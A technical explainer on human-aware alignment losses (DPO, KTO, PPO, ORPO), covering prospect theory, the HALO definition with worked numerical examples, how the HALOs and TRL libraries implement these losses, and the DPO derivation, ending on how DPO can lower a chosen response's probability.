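# Human-aware loss functions (DPO, KTO, PPO, ORPO) and how their implementations differ

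## What makes a loss function "human-aware"

Human-aware loss functions (HALOs) are a family of training objectives for aligning language models with human feedback. A loss function turns a model's behaviour on its training data into a single number, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower that number. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) named and defined the family, drawing on prospect theory, a behavioural economics account of how people weigh gains and losses. Under its definition, the family includes Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the clipped form of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which the paper introduced. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) is usually listed with them, but it has no reference model, so its membership is doubtful.

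Several open-source libraries implement these losses. Two libraries may compute different quantities under the same name, so a reported DPO result depends on the code as well as the formula.

### Training on feedback

Developers usually train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues this task on a smaller dataset closer to the intended use, typically instructions paired with suitable answers. Both stages use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log of the probability the model gives to the target text. SFT gives the model answers to imitate, but no information about which answers to avoid or which of two passable answers people prefer.

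Feedback supplies that information, and it comes in two main forms. A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for "winning", l for "losing"). Binary feedback labels a single response as desirable or undesirable. Contextual AI, where three of *KTO*'s five authors worked, gives the example of customer conversations that a business can sort by whether they ended in a sale. Such records are plentiful, whereas preference pairs usually require somebody to compare two answers to the same prompt. Labelling the chosen response desirable and the rejected one undesirable turns a pair into two binary examples. *KTO* does this in its experiments but calls the assumption behind it naive, since a response can lose a comparison and still be good.

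Most of the losses involve two models. The policy, π_θ, is the model being trained, with adjustable parameters θ. The reference model, π_ref, is usually a frozen copy of the model from which training started, and it is the baseline for measuring how far the policy has moved.

Measuring that movement requires the probability that each model gives to a whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. This product is so small that people work with its logarithm instead. The sequence log-probability, log π(y|x), is the sum of the log-probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of response y after prompt x, measured in nats if the logarithms are natural. The sum is never positive, and it tends to be lower for long responses because they have more terms. Dividing it by the number of tokens gives the average log-probability.

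An invented pair of responses to one prompt can serve as the test case for every loss in the family:

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 20 | 40 |
| Policy log-probability | −18 | −43 |
| Reference log-probability | −20 | −40 |
| Log-ratio (policy minus reference) | +2 | −3 |
| Average log-probability, policy | −0.9 | −1.075 |
| Average log-probability, reference | −1.0 | −1.0 |

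The log-ratio of +2 means that the policy gives the chosen response about 7.4 times (e²) the probability that the reference model gives it. The log-ratio of −3 means that the policy gives the rejected response about a twentieth of its probability under the reference model. Both changes are in the desired direction. The raw log-probabilities would be misleading here because most of the gap between −18 and −43 comes from length. The reference model gave both responses the same average log-probability per token.

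A log-ratio describes one response. To describe how far the policy as a whole has drifted on a prompt, one averages the log-ratio over responses that the policy itself would generate. The result is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

```
KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) = average, over y drawn from π_θ, of log[ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]
```

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. If the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92. The KL divergence is their average under the policy, 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, or about 0.19 nats. This average is never negative, even though individual log-ratios can be, and it is zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities.

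Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was the established way of training on preferences before the closed-form losses arrived, and its objective still underlies most of them. It starts from an assumption about where preferences come from, the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden reward r and the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference:

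```
P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

The function σ is the logistic function. A reward gap of zero gives an even chance, a gap of 1 gives 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives 88 per cent. Nobody can observe the hidden reward, so developers train a separate reward model, r_φ, to give high probability to the preferences that people actually expressed. They then train the policy to

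```
maximise   average of r_φ(x, y)  −  β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref),   with y drawn from π_θ
```

The KL term limits how far the policy drifts from the reference model, because a policy trained only to maximize reward may lose other qualities, such as grammatical text. The factor β controls the strength of this penalty. The reward model scores responses that the policy generates, so ordinary gradient descent does not apply directly, and developers use a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as PPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues describe the procedure as slow, largely because generation is slow, and often unstable. These problems are the practical reason for wanting losses that work on a fixed set of responses.

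The optimal policy for this objective gives each response the probability π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), divided by a constant for the prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The log-ratio can therefore stand in for a reward. With β = 0.1, the chosen response in the example has an implied reward of 0.2 and the rejected one has −0.3. These values come from the two models' probabilities alone, without scores from a person or a reward model. The HALO definition starts from this implied reward.

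### Prospect theory

Suppose a gamble pays $100 with 80 per cent probability and loses $100 with 20 per cent probability. Its expected value is a gain of $60, and classical decision theory has a rational agent demand that much to give the gamble up. Most people would settle for far less, as Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, point out when they introduce prospect theory with this case. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the theory to account for such choices. Its central piece is a value function, which converts an outcome z into the value that a person feels it to have:

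```
v(z) =  (z − z0)^α          if z is at or above z0
v(z) = −λ · (z0 − z)^α      if z is below z0
```

The reference point, z0, is the level at which a person counts an outcome as neither gain nor loss. When the exponent α is below 1, each additional dollar matters less the farther the outcome already is from the reference point, which is called diminishing sensitivity. When the multiplier λ is above 1, a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size, which is called loss aversion. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted the function to experiments that asked people what guaranteed sum they would take instead of a monetary gamble. Ethayarajh and colleagues report median values of α = 0.88 and λ = 2.25, and add that individuals differed and that later work proposed other functional forms.

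With these parameters, the gamble's calculated value roughly matches how people treat it. If the reference point is zero, winning $100 has a value of 100^0.88, about 57.5, and losing $100 has a value of −2.25 × 57.5, about −129.5. Weighted by the probabilities, the total is 46.0 − 25.9 = 20.1. The certain sum with the same value is about $30, half the gamble's expected value. Nearly all of this reduction comes from loss aversion. If λ were 1 and α stayed at 0.88, the certain sum would be about $56.

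The reference point matters at least as much as the other two numbers. Someone who already counts on having $60 sees the same gamble as a gain of $40 against a loss of $160. The weighted total is then about −18.6, so a bet that looked attractive now looks bad, even though the payoffs and probabilities haven't changed.

Risk aversion refers to the value function's curvature, or how it flattens as gains grow, while loss aversion refers to how much steeper the function is below the reference point than above it. The standard function also flattens as losses grow, which makes people seek risk when they are losing. A minority of Kahneman and Tversky's early subjects were risk-averse for both gains and losses. Ethayarajh and colleagues later used this finding to justify a loose definition of a human-aware loss function.

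Prospect theory also includes a weighting function, which describes how people misjudge probabilities. The *KTO* paper omits it, arguing that people never see a language model's full probability distribution. Liu and colleagues reintroduce it a year later.

### The definition of a HALO

The step from gambles to language models consists in changing what counts as an outcome. In place of dollars, Ethayarajh and colleagues use the log-ratio between policy and reference model, in nats. A desirable response should end up above the reference point and an undesirable one below it. Formally, a function f of the two models is a human-aware loss if there are suitable choices of l, Q, v, a and C_D for which

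```
r_θ(x, y) = l(y) · log[ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

f(π_θ, π_ref) = E over (x, y) in D of { a(x, y) · v( r_θ(x, y) − E over y' from Q of r_θ(x, y') ) } + C_D
```

Here E stands for an average and D for the feedback data.

Here r_θ is the implied reward, and l(y) is a positive normalising factor that sets its scale. DPO uses l(y) = β. The factor may depend on the response, so the definition also allows dividing by length. This choice can change which response has the implied reward that is larger in magnitude. In the example, l(y) = 1 gives +2 for the chosen response and −3 for the rejected one, while l(y) equal to one over the number of tokens gives +0.1 and −0.075.

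Q, the reference-point distribution, describes the responses y' against which the loss compares a given response. The reference point is their average implied reward. If Q puts all its weight on the rejected response, as in DPO, and l(y) = 1, the reference point is −3 and the chosen response counts as a gain of 5. If Q is the policy itself, the reference point is the KL divergence, which is the idea behind KTO. If that divergence were 1 nat, the chosen response would be a gain of 1 and the rejected one a loss of 4. The same two log-ratios give different gains and losses depending on Q, as the gamble did when the player already counted on $60.

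The value function v turns the gain or loss into what Ethayarajh and colleagues call the human value of the response. It must never decrease. Ethayarajh's lecture slides, *Human-Aware Losses for Alignment*, present a form of the definition that also requires v to be concave for gains, meaning that it never steepens as they grow. It need not be steeper for losses than for gains. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025), which adapts the idea to continuous control, describes v as a function that gives gains and losses different weights. That fits Kahneman and Tversky's function but is stricter than the definition. The *KTO* paper treats loss aversion as a common feature of human-aware loss functions but does not require it, because it does not hold for every person or situation.

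The coefficient a(x, y) determines whether training raises or lowers a response's value. Training minimises f, so a desirable response gets a negative coefficient, which makes the loss fall as the response's value rises. An undesirable response can get a positive coefficient. The constant C_D depends only on the dataset. It can keep a loss from going below zero, but it doesn't affect training because it doesn't change with the policy.

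Suppose a loss uses Kahneman and Tversky's value function, with l(y) = 1, a reference point of zero, and coefficients of −1 for the chosen response and +1 for the rejected one. If the chosen response has a reward of 2, its value is 2^0.88, or about 1.84. If the rejected response has a reward of −3, its value is −2.25 × 3^0.88, or about −5.92. Multiplying each value by its coefficient gives −1.84 and −5.92, which average −3.88, and adding C_D gives the loss. No one is known to train with exactly this formula. When Ethayarajh and colleagues designed KTO, they replaced the value function with a logistic curve because the exponent makes optimisation difficult. According to Liu and colleagues, human-aware losses differ in the shape of v and in the distribution used to set the reference point.

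The definition differs between versions of the paper, so it matters which one is cited. An early draft allowed any reward function that ranked responses consistently, and tied the reward to the log-ratio only in particular cases. The version in the slides defines the reward as a scaled log-ratio and restricts the coefficients to +1 and −1. The current version revises the proofs, allows coefficients with weights as well as signs, and allows the value function v to vary from example to example. Its proof for DPO shows only that v never decreases, and treats the rejected response as part of the input so that the reference point can depend on it. DPO and the clipped form of PPO qualify in every version, though the arguments differ somewhat.

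Ethayarajh and colleagues liken "human-aware" to "hardware-aware", a term for algorithms that take account of certain features of the chips they run on. A hardware-aware algorithm does not contain a model of the whole chip, and they do not claim that a human-aware loss contains a full model of a person. That restraint is warranted, because the "outcome" that the formula evaluates is the log-ratio between two models, which people giving feedback on text do not perceive, and because Kahneman and Tversky measured their curve on money. Ethayarajh lists as an open problem what a value function specific to language, health or finance would look like, and he suggests that a financial-advice bot and a video-game character might call for different ones. The conference version of the paper, *Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (2024), says only that the success of losses such as DPO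 over cross-entropy can "partly" be ascribed to their membership of the family, and it denies that any single HALO is best everywhere. On this reading, the definition describes a loss's mathematical form and does not establish whether that form is useful because it resembles human judgement.

### The invariance test

The form excludes some losses, and a quick way to find them is to use the same model as both the policy and the reference model. Every log-ratio is then log 1 = 0, so every implied reward is zero, and so is the reference point, whatever Q is. The formula reduces to the average of a(x, y) · v(0), plus C_D, both of which depend only on the data. A human-aware loss must therefore have the same value whichever model is used in both places. This is the invariance condition in the revised proofs.

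The condition excludes some losses only because the definition does not let l, v, a or C_D depend on either model. Without that rule, one could put any loss entirely inside C_D. Only the reference-point distribution Q may depend on the models, and this does not weaken the condition here, since an average of zeros is zero under any distribution.

DPO passes this test because its loss is −log σ(0) = log 2, about 0.693, when the policy and reference models are identical. (The revised proof gives 0, which is correct for the quantity inside the value function but not for the loss.) A DPO run normally starts with the policy as an exact copy of the reference model, so a first loss far from 0.693 suggests a mistake in the set-up.

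A loss that is constant in this test can still provide a training signal. The test swaps both models together, but training keeps the reference model fixed while the policy changes, and the loss changes with the policy from the first step.

Conditional SFT fails the test. The *KTO* paper adopts this method from Korbak and colleagues. The trainer puts one control token before good responses and another before bad ones, then trains with ordinary cross-entropy. When using the model, the developer adds the "good" token to the prompt to get good behaviour. The method learns from both kinds of feedback, but its loss is minus the log-probability of the text, with no reference model to subtract. Ignoring the control tokens, the loss averages (20 + 40)/2 = 30 with the example's reference model in both places and (18 + 43)/2 = 30.5 with the example's policy in both places. The loss depends on which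 model is chosen, and no choice of v or C_D can change that. Plain supervised fine-tuning fails for the same reason.

Sequence-Likelihood Calibration (SLiC), a method of Zhao and colleagues, is a closer case because it uses preference pairs and even mentions the reference model. Its loss adds two terms:

```
L_cal = average of max( 0, δ − log[ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_θ(y_l|x) ] )
L_reg = average, over y drawn from π_ref, of −log π_θ(y|x)

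L_SLiC = L_cal + λ_reg · L_reg
```

The calibration term L_cal is positive until the chosen response is more probable than the rejected one by a margin δ, and zero after that. The regularisation term L_reg keeps the policy close to the reference model by training it on text that the reference model generates. (Its weight, λ_reg, is unrelated to loss aversion.) When the two models are identical, L_reg is the average of −log π(y|x) over the model's own output. This is the model's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, and it differs between models, so the full loss is not human-aware. Ethayarajh and colleagues, who used SLiC and conditional SFT as the non-members in their experiments, found sampling from the reference model too slow and computed L_reg on the fine-tuning data instead. That version is not human-aware either, because if the chosen response were the fine-tuning target,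 L_reg would be 20 with the example's reference model as both policy and reference, and 18 with the example's policy as both.

Whether L_cal alone counts as a human-aware loss depends on the version of the definition. The early draft classified it as one and attributed the full loss's failure to the regularisation term only. Under the log-ratio form, L_cal fails too, because it compares the policy's probabilities for two responses with each other and never with the reference model's. The running example doesn't show this because, with δ = 1, the chosen response leads by 20 nats under the reference model and 25 under the policy, both far beyond the margin, so the term is zero in both cases. For a pair where the lead is 0.5 nats under one model and 0.2 under another, the term is 0.5 and 0.8, respectively.

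## The HALOs library and the other libraries that implement these losses

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained their DPO, KTO, PPO, SLiC and conditional SFT models with a single codebase, which Contextual AI published as HALOs, named after this family of losses. Its developers have since revised it heavily. Many people who use these losses never use HALOs and instead train with TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning), Hugging Face's general-purpose library, or with tools built on it.

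### How the HALOs library works

The current README is titled *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)*, with "centered" replacing the original "aware". It describes a small Python library that separates data loading, training and sampling. A data loader turns a dataset into batches, a trainer computes the loss and updates the policy, and a separate script generates responses from the trained model. In the README's example, one command fine-tunes Llama-3-8B and saves it to disk, and a second loads the saved model and trains it with KTO.

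The stages are easy to repeat because they are separate. After a round of training, a developer can sample responses from the new policy, run a script that labels them using a reward model, and train on the resulting preference dataset in the next round. The loss still uses a fixed set of responses within each round, but those responses now come from a recent version of the policy.

The trainers share most of their code through inheritance, which lets a class reuse another class's functions and replace some of them. `BasicTrainer` contains the general training code. `PairedPreferenceTrainer` extends it for losses that use preference pairs, such as DPO, and `UnpairedPreferenceTrainer` extends it for losses that use binary feedback, such as KTO. A new loss usually inherits from one of these two and replaces only the function that computes the loss.

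Each loss also has a configuration file that specifies its trainer, its data loader and settings such as β. Hydra, a configuration tool, combines this file with others for the model and the run, and a user can override the settings on the command line. The β in the repository's file may therefore not be the one a particular run used.

Memory is the main practical constraint because training must hold the policy, its gradients and the optimiser state, and most of these losses also need a reference model. By default, the library uses Fully Sharded Data Parallel (FSDP), a PyTorch method that splits all of this across several GPUs. Users can reduce memory use further with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The library merges these matrices into the model before the final save.

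Another option is to cache the reference model's log-probabilities. The reference model is frozen, so its values for a fixed dataset, such as the −20 and −40 in the running example, never change. The library can compute them once and save them to a file for later jobs that use the same reference model. For a model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, this removes about 16 GB of weights from the GPUs during training. Both LoRA and caching can introduce small numerical differences.

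### Adding a loss

A developer who wants to try a new loss in the current version works through these steps:

1. Supply the data. This means writing a short function in `dataloader.py` that returns the training or test split, or passing the path to a JSON file of binary or pairwise feedback.
2. Choose a data loader. The existing ones usually suffice, unless the developer wants something unusual such as turning numerical scores into preferences.
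3. Write a trainer that inherits from the paired or unpaired class and replaces its `loss` function. The function receives the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses. It returns the loss for each response, along with the implied rewards for the logs.
4. Add a configuration file for the loss.
5. Launch the job by naming the loss, the model and the datasets, then sample from the trained model and evaluate it.

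The configuration file in *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)* is only four lines long:

```
name: dummy-kto
beta: 0.1
trainer: DummyKTOTrainer
dataloader: UnpairedPreferenceDataLoader
```

The trainer that it names computes a simplified loss, which the developers say is not the library's real KTO. In the notation of the running example, it amounts to

```
K_c = max( 0, mean log-ratio of the chosen responses in the batch )
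K_r = max( 0, mean log-ratio of the rejected responses in the batch )

loss for a chosen response   = 1 − σ( β · (log-ratio − K_c) )
loss for a rejected response = 1 − σ( β · (K_r − log-ratio) )
```

Suppose a batch contains only the example's pair. The chosen response has a log-ratio of +2, so K_c is also 2 and the loss is 1 − σ(0) = 0.5. The rejected response has a log-ratio of −3, so K_r is 0 and the loss is 1 − σ(0.3), about 0.426.

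The first of these losses compares the chosen response with itself, so it stays at 0.5 for any positive log-ratio, which is why nobody should train with the dummy. The code also lets gradients flow through K_c, and they cancel exactly. The chosen response therefore contributes nothing to training, while the probability of the rejected one still falls. A larger batch doesn't fully fix this, because raising every chosen log-ratio by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged as long as the mean is positive.

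The original version's README has a similar tutorial, but its simplified KTO compares each chosen response with the rejected responses in the batch, and each rejected response with the chosen ones. With the same estimate and the same floor at zero, the chosen response's reference point would be 0 instead of 2, and its loss would be 1 − σ(0.2), about 0.450.

### The original version and the Archangel models

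The original HALOs code is still in the repository's "legacy" branch. According to that branch's README, Contextual AI's *Human-Aware Loss Functions (HALOs)*, the developers built on the DPO repository and kept many of its design choices. They gave each loss its own trainer and added KTO, an offline form of PPO, and SLiC.

With this version, Contextual AI trained Archangel, a suite of 70 models that it described as the largest set of language models aligned with human feedback. It applied ten training recipes to each of seven base models: Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8, 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, and Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. Eight of the recipes use PPO, DPO, KTO or conditional SFT, either directly on the base model or after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The other two are SFT alone and SLiC, and the suite does not include ORPO.

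Anyone who wants to rerun the Archangel experiments should use the legacy branch, because the two versions differ in more than their commands. The original dataset functions take the pieces of text that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, while the current function's signature doesn't include them. The two versions may therefore tokenize the same conversation differently, which would change every log-probability that follows. The evaluations also differ. Contextual AI originally had GPT-4 compare a model's response with the human-chosen response in the dataset. The current instructions use AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges responses to a fixed set of instructions, and standard benchmarks such as the mathematics test GSM8K. Running the current library with Archangel's settings would be a new experiment, and a different result would not by itself be evidence against the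 paper.

Package versions are another obstacle. The developers warn in *Human-Centered Loss Functions (HALOs)* that there is "no guarantee the code will run" if a user changes them. The original README lists exact versions for most packages, including PyTorch 2.1.1 and Transformers 4.35.2, in case the prepared environment fails to install. But it gives no version for `datasets`, which loads the training data, so people who follow the list at different times may get different versions. The hardware requirement is also considerable. Contextual AI trained every Archangel model on one machine with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. The original version of the library could not spread a job across several machines, although the current one can.

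Contextual AI published the weights of all 70 models, so a researcher can rerun an evaluation without repeating the training, or compare a newly trained model with the published one. If the same judge scores both models, this separates a difference in training from a difference in evaluation.

Contextual AI still hosts HALOs publicly on GitHub, where it has 905 stars and 52 forks. These counts don't show whether anyone still fixes bugs, so it is unclear how actively the library is maintained. Newcomers can check the dates of recent commits before choosing it for a long project.

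### TRL's stable and experimental tiers

The HALOs developers acknowledge that their library has less functionality than TRL or Axolotl, another popular training tool, but its components are separate and its code is easy to extend and small enough to modify by hand. Hugging Face chose to support a wider range of methods in TRL. It announced the library's first major release on 31 March 2026 in *TRL v1.0* (2026), reporting more than 75 methods for training a model after pretraining and 3 million downloads a month.

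TRL has so many methods that keeping them all reliable is hard, particularly when other software depends on the library. Axolotl and a similar tool, Unsloth, use TRL's trainers directly, so a renamed argument or a changed default in TRL could break their users' programs. Hugging Face therefore divides the library into two tiers. The stable tier follows semantic versioning, in which any change that breaks existing programs requires a new first number, such as going from version 1 to version 2. Hugging Face may change or remove anything in the experimental tier in any release.

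The division began before v1.0. An older edition of Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* documentation shows KTO being imported from the main package, like any other trainer. According to the release notes on Hugging Face's *Releases* page, v0.24.0 introduced the experimental package, and v0.26.0 moved KTO, PPO and ORPO into it and added warnings for people who used the trainers' old locations. According to Hugging Face's *Migrating from TRL v0 to v1*, most of the structural changes had shipped by v0.29, so v1.0 broke little for users who had kept up with releases.

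After v1.0, Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation listed DPO as stable, along with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. It listed KTO, PPO and ORPO as experimental. Some editions of the documentation date KTO's move to experimental status to v1.0 rather than v0.26.0, but the release notes are a better guide to when the code moved. The new arrangement became part of a formal stability promise in v1.0.

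KTO returned to TRL's main package after v1.0 and no later than v1.11.0. The v1.0 announcement listed it among the next candidates for promotion, and a warning in the v1-series documentation for Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* described its return as "a high-priority task". The trainer first had to be reorganised to match the other core trainers, and a later edition of the *KTO Trainer* page credits Albert Villanova del Moral with that work. By v1.11.0, users again imported KTO from the main package, according to the package description of Hugging Face's *TRL*. A later trainer list on the *TRL* page still marks PPO and ORPO as experimental, but no longer marks KTO.

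These moves can mislead anyone reading old training scripts. The line `from trl import KTOTrainer` worked before the move and works again in v1.11.0, but the code behind it has changed, so a script can run without errors in both versions and still not reproduce the earlier experiment. Recording the version number avoids this confusion.

A loss's tier is a poor guide to its merits, because Hugging Face promotes methods by weighing how many people use them against how much work they take to maintain. A method can qualify by becoming easier to maintain. PPO is marked experimental on that basis, not because it was found to train worse models than DPO. A stable loss can also give different results after an update, since semantic versioning protects the way a program calls the library, and a correction to a loss can change its value without changing the call.

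In v1, the trainers for SFT, DPO and reward models also stopped removing certain empty values from datasets before training. Hugging Face tells users whose older datasets contain such values to remove them by hand. When GRPO uses the fast generation engine vLLM, v1 generates responses within the training process by default, instead of on a separate server. Users who rely on a separate server now have to request it.

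TRL also differs from HALOs in how its trainers share code. HALOs puts shared code in parent classes, so a change to `UnpairedPreferenceTrainer` reaches every loss that inherits the changed part. Hugging Face avoids this for methods whose future is uncertain, and gives DPO and KTO as an example of two trainers that should not have a common parent of their own. Developers instead copy code between trainers and try to keep the copies alike. This lets them change one method without breaking another, but it also allows the copies to diverge. A comparison of DPO with KTO in TRL may therefore include differences in data handling that are unrelated to either loss. In HALOs, the more likely risk is a fault in shared code, which affects several losses at once and may not show up when a researcher compares them.

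### Libraries that wrap TRL and libraries with their own code

The v1.0 announcement compares TRL with eight other libraries. This is Hugging Face's own assessment of its competitors, and the company says some of the entries are qualitative judgements. The entries on supported methods are more concrete. LLaMA-Factory, which runs many kinds of fine-tuning from a single script, gets DPO, KTO, ORPO and PPO from TRL, while OpenRLHF and verl have their own code and concentrate on reinforcement learning. The table combines that comparison with the two HALOs READMEs and TRL's trainer lists. A dash means the relevant source lists no such loss.

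| Library | DPO | KTO | PPO | ORPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HALOs, legacy branch | yes | yes | offline | – | – |
| HALOs, current version | yes | yes | offline | yes | – |
| TRL v1.0 | stable | experimental | experimental | experimental | stable |
| TRL v1.11.0 | stable | stable | experimental | experimental | stable |
| LLaMA-Factory | through TRL | through TRL | through TRL | through TRL | – |
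| OpenRLHF | own code | – | own code | – | own code |
| verl | – | – | own code | – | own code |

The last three rows describe the libraries as of March 2026, when all three were under active development. The HALOs rows are not exhaustive, since the README lists losses as examples.

The gaps for OpenRLHF and verl reflect their focus on large-scale online training, which alternates between generating responses and learning from them. Large models need many machines for both steps, so the two libraries use Ray, which distributes work across machines, to coordinate them. Hugging Face notes that developers have tested verl on a model with 671 billion parameters. TRL is simpler to set up and can run on one GPU, but it has no built-in way to split individual layers across GPUs. A loss such as KTO, which needs only a fixed dataset, benefits much less from the more complex setup of OpenRLHF and verl.

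For the libraries that depend on TRL, the table shows where the trainer comes from, but the loss may still differ from TRL's. A tool can inherit a TRL trainer and replace the function that computes the loss, as a HALOs developer does in the third step above. It can also require an older version of TRL. KTO results from LLaMA-Factory and TRL may therefore differ because of LLaMA-Factory's own changes or because of the TRL version it uses, and a researcher needs the version numbers of both libraries to tell which.

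## Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)

DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model and without generating text during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives the method by rearranging the RLHF objective so that it contains only the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and the reference model, which a developer can compute. The method appeared in May 2023, when many groups were struggling to build open-source versions of RLHF, but Lambert recounts in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that people needed until about the autumn to find the data and settings that made DPO work.

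### From the RLHF objective to the loss

RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Dividing this objective by −β turns it into something to minimise:

```
minimise   average, over y drawn from π, of  log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] − r(x, y)/β
```

The next step is to absorb the reward into the denominator of the log-ratio. This requires a constant for each prompt, the partition function Z(x), which makes the resulting probabilities sum to one:

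```
Z(x)    = sum over all y of  π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β )
π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)
```

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, the optimal policy is π\*, where the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero.

The prompt from the first section has two possible responses, each with a probability of 0.5 under the reference model. If β is 0.1 and the rewards are 0.139 and 0, the exponentials are 4 and 1, and Z is 2.5. The optimal policy therefore gives the responses probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

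For real text, Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. Rafailov and colleagues get round this by solving for the reward:

```
r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)
```

In the two-response case, the first reward is 0.047 + 0.092 = 0.139 and the second is −0.092 + 0.092 = 0. The Z term is the same for both. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the term cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π\*, and choosing its parameters to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, gives the DPO loss:

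```
L_DPO = average of −log σ( β · log[ π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β · log[ π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ] )
```

The DPO loss is the loss used to train a reward model in RLHF, with the implied reward in place of the reward model's score. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this substitution does not restrict which preferences DPO can represent. If the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, any reward function equals a scaled log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

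With β = 0.1, the running example's implied rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin between them is 0.5. The policy's implied probability for the recorded preference is σ(0.5), about 62 per cent, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), about 0.474, down from 0.693 when training began. The code in the DPO paper and in Lambert's slides groups the same four log-probabilities differently. It takes the policy's gap between the two responses (−18 + 43 = 25), subtracts the reference model's gap (−20 + 40 = 20), and multiplies the remaining 5 by β.

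### The gradient and its weight

The gradient shows what a training step does to the two responses. Writing r_w and r_l for their implied rewards, it is, for one pair,

```
gradient of the loss = −β · σ( r_l − r_w ) · [ gradient of log π_θ(y_w|x) − gradient of log π_θ(y_l|x) ]
```

Training moves against this gradient, which pushes the chosen response up and the rejected one down with equal coefficients. The factor σ(r_l − r_w) is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on how well the implied rewards already order the pair. It is 0.5 at the start of training and about 0.378 in the example. If the margin were −0.5, with the pair in the wrong order, the weight would be 0.622. At a margin of 5 it would be 0.007, and the pair would hardly affect training. (The paper's appendix prints the weight with its sign reversed, which would give 0.622 for the example. The version in the main text is correct.)

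The reference model affects the gradient only through this weight. Without the weight, training would keep pushing every rejected response down at full strength, however improbable it had already become. Rafailov and colleagues tested unlikelihood training, which lacks this weight, as a baseline. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the trained model produced a few words and then repeated "when" until the end. They attribute this to the unconstrained lowering of probabilities. For summarisation, they published only sample outputs because they considered the responses too poor to include in the main comparison, but the failure is so extreme that a score would add little.

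The weight also explains how β limits the policy's drift. It falls to 0.1 when the margin reaches about 2.2, which requires a gap of 22 nats between the two log-ratios with β = 0.1, but only 4.4 nats with β = 0.5. A higher β therefore makes the push fade sooner and keeps the policy closer to the reference model. Library documentation can obscure this effect. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page for TRL associates a higher β with less deviation from the reference model, but the documentation for EasyDeL, another training library, describes higher values as making training focus more on matching preferences. Both descriptions have some basis, because β also multiplies the gradient, which strengthens the initial push.

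### DPO as a human-aware loss

DPO fits the HALO definition when the normalising factor l is β, the value function v is log σ, the coefficient a is −1, the constant C_D is zero, and the reference-point distribution Q puts all its weight on the rejected response. In the example, the chosen response has an implied reward of 0.2 against a reference point of −0.3, so it counts as a gain of 0.5. Its value is log σ(0.5) = −0.474, and multiplying by a gives a loss of 0.474.

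Like Kahneman and Tversky's value function, the log-sigmoid is loss-averse, meaning that a loss changes the value more than an equal gain does. In their function the ratio between the two changes is the same at every size, but in the log-sigmoid it grows. Relative to the log-sigmoid's value at zero, a gain of 0.5 adds 0.219 and a loss of 0.5 subtracts 0.281, which is 1.3 times as much. At 5, the ratio is 6.3, because no gain can add more than 0.693. Kahneman and Tversky's curve also flattens for large losses, whereas the log-sigmoid approaches a straight line.

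The slope of this value function equals the weight in the gradient. The slope approaches 1 for large losses, so a pair that the policy ranks in the wrong order by a wide margin gets nearly full weight, even when the pair is mislabeled.

In this scheme, the rejected response has no value of its own and serves only as the reference point. Training can also change this reference point, so the chosen response's gain grows equally whether its own implied reward rises or the rejected response's falls by the same amount.

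### Why the chosen response can become less probable

If both log-ratios in the example fell by 10, to −8 and −13, the margin would stay at 0.5, the loss at 0.474 and the weight at 0.378. But the policy would now give the chosen response about one three-thousandth of its probability under the reference model.

The lost probability must go to other responses. An invented prompt shows how DPO can favour such a shift, with β = 0.1:

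| | Chosen | Rejected | All other responses | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.626 |
| Policy B | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.9495 | 0.489 |

Policy B has a lower DPO loss than policy A because it nearly eliminates the rejected response, even though it halves the probability of the chosen response while policy A quadruples it. About 95 per cent of policy B's output consists of responses that are not in the preference data.

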